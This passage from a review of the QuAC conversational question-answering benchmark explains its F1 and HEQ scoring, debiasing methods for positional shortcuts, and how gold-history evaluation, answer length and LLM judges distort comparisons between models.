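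The improvement came with a drop in F1 on normal SQuAD questions, from 80.6 to 75.9. The 51.8 is also somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues set the strength of the penalty using the test data, as they acknowledge, and designed this bias-only model with the misleading sentences in mind. A less tailored bias-only model gave 48.3.

None of their five test settings used QuAC, although the transition matrix would have made a natural bias-only model. The closest later test is in *Look at the First Sentence*, where Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT only on SQuAD questions answered in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 37.5 F1 on the full development set, compared with 85.1 after training on the same number of random questions. The product of experts raised the lower score only to 42.2, but learned-mixin raised it to 81.6. The learned-mixin result is encouraging for QuAC,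 although a bias towards the first sentence is much simpler than one that moves with each answer, and Ko and colleagues had made it as extreme as possible.

Other researchers worked on the bias-only model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced it with a generic weak model, so that nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that these methods work less well when the bias-only model's probabilities are unreliable, for example when it is right less often than its confidence implies. Correcting the probabilities raised the accuracy of a product of experts from 62.0% to 65.9% on a fact-checking test, but made learned-mixin worse on one test of whether a sentence follows from another.

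Progress has been small on questions derived from QuAC. Liu and colleagues tried a different remedy, also training the model on answers it had generated before fine-tuning, when it depended less on position. This raised the score from 20.8 to 21.9 on the questions that don't fit the position pattern.

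## How QuAC scores a model, and where the scores mislead

QuAC's scores measure how closely a model's answers match those of several people who read the same passage. They work reasonably well for comparing similar models on a fixed set of conversations. They are less reliable for estimating how often a model would satisfy someone seeking information, partly because the model never has to continue a conversation from its own wrong answers and partly because a correct answer in different words loses credit.

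### From five human answers to one score

For each question, a model receives the passage and the history, which always contains the human answers, even where the model answered differently. Researchers call this gold history. The scorer then compares the model's answer with the five reference answers (the teacher's and the four collected later).

These five people sometimes disagree about whether the passage answers the question. If most of the five marked "no answer", the scorer discards the other answers; otherwise, it discards every "no answer". Choi and colleagues adopted this rule because the later workers could cheat by marking "no answer" every time.

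The scorer measures human F1 by comparing each of the five reference answers with the other four, keeping the best match, and averaging the five results. A model compared with all five references would have one more chance of a good match than a person does, so the scorer also leaves out each reference in turn for the model and averages the five results. Suppose a model's answer has an F1 of 0.9 with one reference and 0.5 with the next-best one. Its best match is 0.9 in four rounds and 0.5 in the round that leaves out the closest reference, so it scores 0.82.

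Finally, the scorer drops questions with a human F1 below 40 (out of 100), which removes about 10% of them. Choi and colleagues examined questions below this threshold and found that many were of poor quality. But the filter also makes models look further behind people, because it removes the questions people do worst on. On all the test questions, people score 74.7 and BiDAF++ with two previous answers scores 57.8, a gap of 16.9 points. After the filter, the scores are 81.1 and 60.1, a gap of 21.0.

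### Human equivalence

Choi and colleagues thought average F1 could mislead because a model can make up for bad answers by scoring above people on questions where people disagree. They added the human equivalence score (HEQ), which measures how often a model's F1 is at least the human F1. HEQ-Q is the percentage of questions where it is, and HEQ-D is the percentage of conversations where it is on every question.

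Here is an invented conversation with three questions:

| Question | Human F1 | Model F1 | Model at least equals people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was she born? | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| What was her childhood like? | 50 | 90 | Yes |
| Why did she leave the band? | 90 | 50 | No |
| Average | 80 | 80 | |

People chose different sentences about her childhood, and the model happened to pick exactly the span that one person chose. That match offsets its poor answer about the band, so its average F1 equals the human average. Its HEQ-Q is 67, and the conversation fails HEQ-D.

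CKT-QA, a combination of several models from Ant Group, leads the official QuAC leaderboard in a copy of the *Question Answering in Context* page. The newest entry in that copy is from August 2022.

| | F1 | HEQ-Q | HEQ-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF++ with two previous answers (2018) | 60.1 | 54.8 | 4.0 |
| CKT-QA (2022) | 76.3 | 73.6 | 17.9 |
| People | 81.1 | 100 | 100 |

CKT-QA closed about three quarters of the gap in F1 but still fell short of people on at least one question in 82% of conversations. That share is high mostly because one failure is enough to count a conversation, and test conversations average 7.3 questions. If a model matches people on 73.6% of questions and its failures are independent, the probability that it matches them on every question in a conversation is about 0.736^7.3, or 11%. The actual 17.9% is higher, probably because failures cluster in difficult conversations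 and some conversations are short. Under the same assumption, a model would need an HEQ-Q of about 91 to reach an HEQ-D of 50.

The human HEQ scores are also 100 by definition. Human F1 is an average over five people, and any one of them would fall below that average on some questions. So a single careful reader would probably score well under 100 on HEQ-D, though Choi and colleagues don't report how far under.

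### When a model has to continue from its own answers

If a model gets the third question in a QuAC dialogue wrong, the fourth question still comes with the right answer to the third. A real user would have seen the wrong answer and might have asked something else.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how much this matters. Crowd workers who couldn't see the passage questioned four models about 100 passages from QuAC's development set, producing 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers. Each worker then read the passage and marked the answers. Two others checked them, because the first workers tended to mark "no answer" as wrong without looking and to accept any answer of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question.

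The simplest of the four models is BERT with the last two questions and answers added to its input. GraphFlow adds a network that links the question, history and passage, and HAM learns which earlier turns matter most. ExCorD, the model from *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*, also trains on questions rewritten to make sense on their own.

| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
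| F1 with gold history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| F1 with predicted history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| F1 with predicted history and rewritten questions | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Correct in live conversations, by human judgement | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

GraphFlow beat BERT on the standard test, which gives models the dataset's own answers (the "gold history") for earlier turns. In live conversations with people, BERT did slightly better than GraphFlow, and ExCorD's lead over HAM almost vanished. Li and colleagues conclude that the standard test doesn't reflect how models perform with people.

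The reversal between BERT and GraphFlow is weak evidence for this. A difference of 1.6 points is within the margin of error for about 3,700 questions per model. The ranking also depends on how often people ask questions the passage doesn't answer. These made up 34.6% of the questions put to BERT and 20.6% of those put to GraphFlow. Li and colleagues think the shares differ because GraphFlow seldom responds "no answer", which gives people more to follow up on. BERT recognised 95.2% of its unanswerable questions but got only 75.9% of the answerable ones right, while GraphFlow's figures were 72.5% and 83.2%. At those rates, BERT would have scored about 79.9% on GraphFlow's mix of questions, just below GraphFlow.

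F1 drops much more with predicted history, where the model's own answers replace the human ones. The drop ranges from 6.5 points for ExCorD to 15.3 for GraphFlow. But some of it is unfair to the models, because the student asked the next question in response to the human answer. In one conversation, the student asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, and the teacher answers "Punch in the Face". The student then asks, "How did it fare?" If the model responded "no answer" to the first question, "it" would no longer refer to anything.

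Li and colleagues examined 100 conversations with ExCorD's answers and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. In 44% of these, a pronoun or phrase had lost its meaning, as in the Frenzal Rhomb example. Another 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and in 17% the right answer had changed. In over a third of the cases where a pronoun or phrase had lost its meaning, ExCorD had given a different but correct answer to an open-ended question.

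They therefore tried repairing the questions. A program identifies what the pronouns in a question refer to, using first the human answers and then the model's as the conversation history. If the results differ, it replaces the pronoun with the name from the human version. For example, "it" becomes "Punch in the Face". The program caught 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid.

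The repair changed no model's F1 by more than 1.4 points. Predicted history had already put BERT back ahead of GraphFlow without it. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues also checked, passage by passage, whether the model with the higher automatic score was the one that did better with human judges. Repairing the questions gave the highest agreement for most pairs, but no automatic method matched the human result on as many as 70% of passages. Chance probably accounts for part of the disagreement, since people had asked each model only about 30 to 40 questions per passage.

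*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in language models that write long replies. The researchers had GPT-5.2 continue recorded ChatGPT conversations, and a second model judged that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies had carried over something harmful from earlier ones, such as a false fact or a setting from a different piece of code. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text and retested 96 of these cases, the problem disappeared from all of them. This result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't repeat an error it can't see. The earlier replies were also ChatGPT's, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.2 handles its own.

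In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own replies. They gave five models tasks piece by piece, then reran each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1, but individual results changed much more, in both directions. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failures became passes and 15% of the passes became failures. The change helped most when the model had to call software functions and did harm when it had to write code, presumably because an earlier draft is useful there.

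A fixed history may still be good enough for ranking models. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) give every model the same earlier replies, written by GPT-4. When they used replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, six versions of the open model Olmo 3 kept the same order on the main score. But each request in their test makes sense on its own, which removes the difficulty Li and colleagues found in QuAC, where a question like "How did it fare?" depends on the previous answer.

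### Correct answers with too many words

The people in the live conversations judged more than 80% of each model's answers correct, although the models' F1 on the standard test was between 63 and 68. Some of this difference arose because people asked the models more open-ended and unanswerable questions, which are easier. Li and colleagues also attribute it to the reference answers, which can't cover every good response to an open-ended question.

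Scoring by word overlap especially penalizes models that write full sentences. Suppose a model answers the question about Daffy Duck's origin with "Daffy Duck first appeared in the 1937 cartoon Porky's Duck Hunt, directed by Tex Avery", and the reference is "first appeared in Porky's Duck Hunt". After the scorer removes stopwords, all five reference words appear among the model's twelve, so recall is 1, precision is 5/12 and F1 is about 0.59. The bare title "Porky's Duck Hunt" scores higher, at 0.75, even though the full sentence is true and more informative.

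Models that copy spans lose credit in the same way. Choi and colleagues calculated that a program that always found the right sentence and recognised unanswerable questions would score 72.7 F1 on the test set and an HEQ-D of only 9.7. CKT-QA scores higher on both. The sentence-finding program would nearly always show its user the answer, so much of the progress at the top of the leaderboard may be in choosing where a span starts and stops.

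*Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from 2024, on both QuAC and CoQA. When given the correct source text for each question, the model scored 83.9 F1 on CoQA and 38.0 on QuAC. Without any source text, it scored 28.9 on CoQA and 19.0 on QuAC.

Llama 3's lower F1 on QuAC than on CoQA may partly reflect answer length. The reference answers in the QuAC data used to test it average about 20 tokens, compared with four in CoQA, and long answers are harder to match word for word. QuAC's questions may well be harder too. F1 alone can't separate the two explanations, so the gap doesn't show that Llama 3 understands CoQA's conversations and not QuAC's.

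Llama 3's score of 38.0 doesn't show that it is worse at answering questions than BiDAF++, which scored 60.1 in 2018. Unlike Llama 3, BiDAF++ had trained on more than 83,000 QuAC questions, from which it could learn how long teachers' spans tend to be and where the next one tends to appear. Alushi and colleagues also used SQuAD's version of F1, which lacks QuAC's stopword rule and leave-one-out average. A low score like this shows that a model doesn't reproduce the spans that QuAC's teachers chose, but someone has to read its answers to find out how many are wrong.

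A model's F1 score can depend more on its instructions than on its ability. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with three different prompts on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. F1 was 18.7 with the first, 36.1 with the second and 52.9 with the third, which asked for terse answers. The researchers attribute the whole difference to the length of the answers. Small leads in F1 between language models therefore mean little unless the models write answers of similar length. Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024) report one such lead in *ChatQA*, where their model averaged 54.14 and GPT-4 averaged 53.90 on ChatRAG Bench, a collection of ten datasets that includes QuAC and CoQA and relies mainly on F1.

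Some later users of QuAC have added exact match, a stricter measure than F1. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) describes F1 and exact match as the dataset's standard evaluation. Choi and colleagues had rejected exact match because the boundaries of QuAC's long answers are too vague.

### Questions that depend on who is asking

Many researchers now have people or language models judge answers instead of counting shared words. Correct answers then don't lose points for different wording, but a judge still has to decide what the questioner wanted. QuAC partly avoids this decision by accepting any of several human answers. Researchers can also give the judge more information about the questioner.

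*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took this approach. Its six authors include Yatskar and Mohit Iyyer, both joint first authors of QuAC. The team drew 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, and kept 1,881 that three language models all classified as too vague to answer well without more information. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", to which the best answer depends on the asker's health.

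For each query, language models wrote about nine follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". The answers describe an imaginary asker, so the method needs no real users. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

The researchers then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. Three people judged each pair of responses to 100 queries, giving 2,700 ratings, and five language models judged the full set. The table shows each model's win rate for one pair, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining results were ties.

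| Who saw the follow-up answers | Human judges: GPT-4o | Human judges: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 53.0% |
| Judges only | 40.9% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Judges and both competing models | 52.8% | 33.0% | 68.1% | 31.8% |

With no information about the asker, both kinds of judge preferred Gemini. When the judges and the competing models all had that information, both kinds preferred GPT-4o. But the models wrote new responses in that condition, so the preference may have changed because GPT-4o is better at following extra instructions, not because the original verdict was wrong.

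The middle row is the better test of the original verdict, because the judges were rating responses written without the extra information. In that row, the human result hardly moved, but the model judges picked a different winner. The model judges also switched winners in the other two pairs, and the human judges did not. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check each stated requirement explicitly, which magnifies small differences. With at most 100 queries per comparison, the human results are too uncertain to rule out a smaller effect.

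The extra information also made judges agree more. In the condition where everyone had it, the share of human judgements that matched the majority rose by 3 to 9 points, although only the largest of the three increases was statistically significant. The model judges' agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and all three increases were significant. This suggests that some of the judges' earlier disagreement came from imagining different askers, though agreement doesn't prove that they were right.
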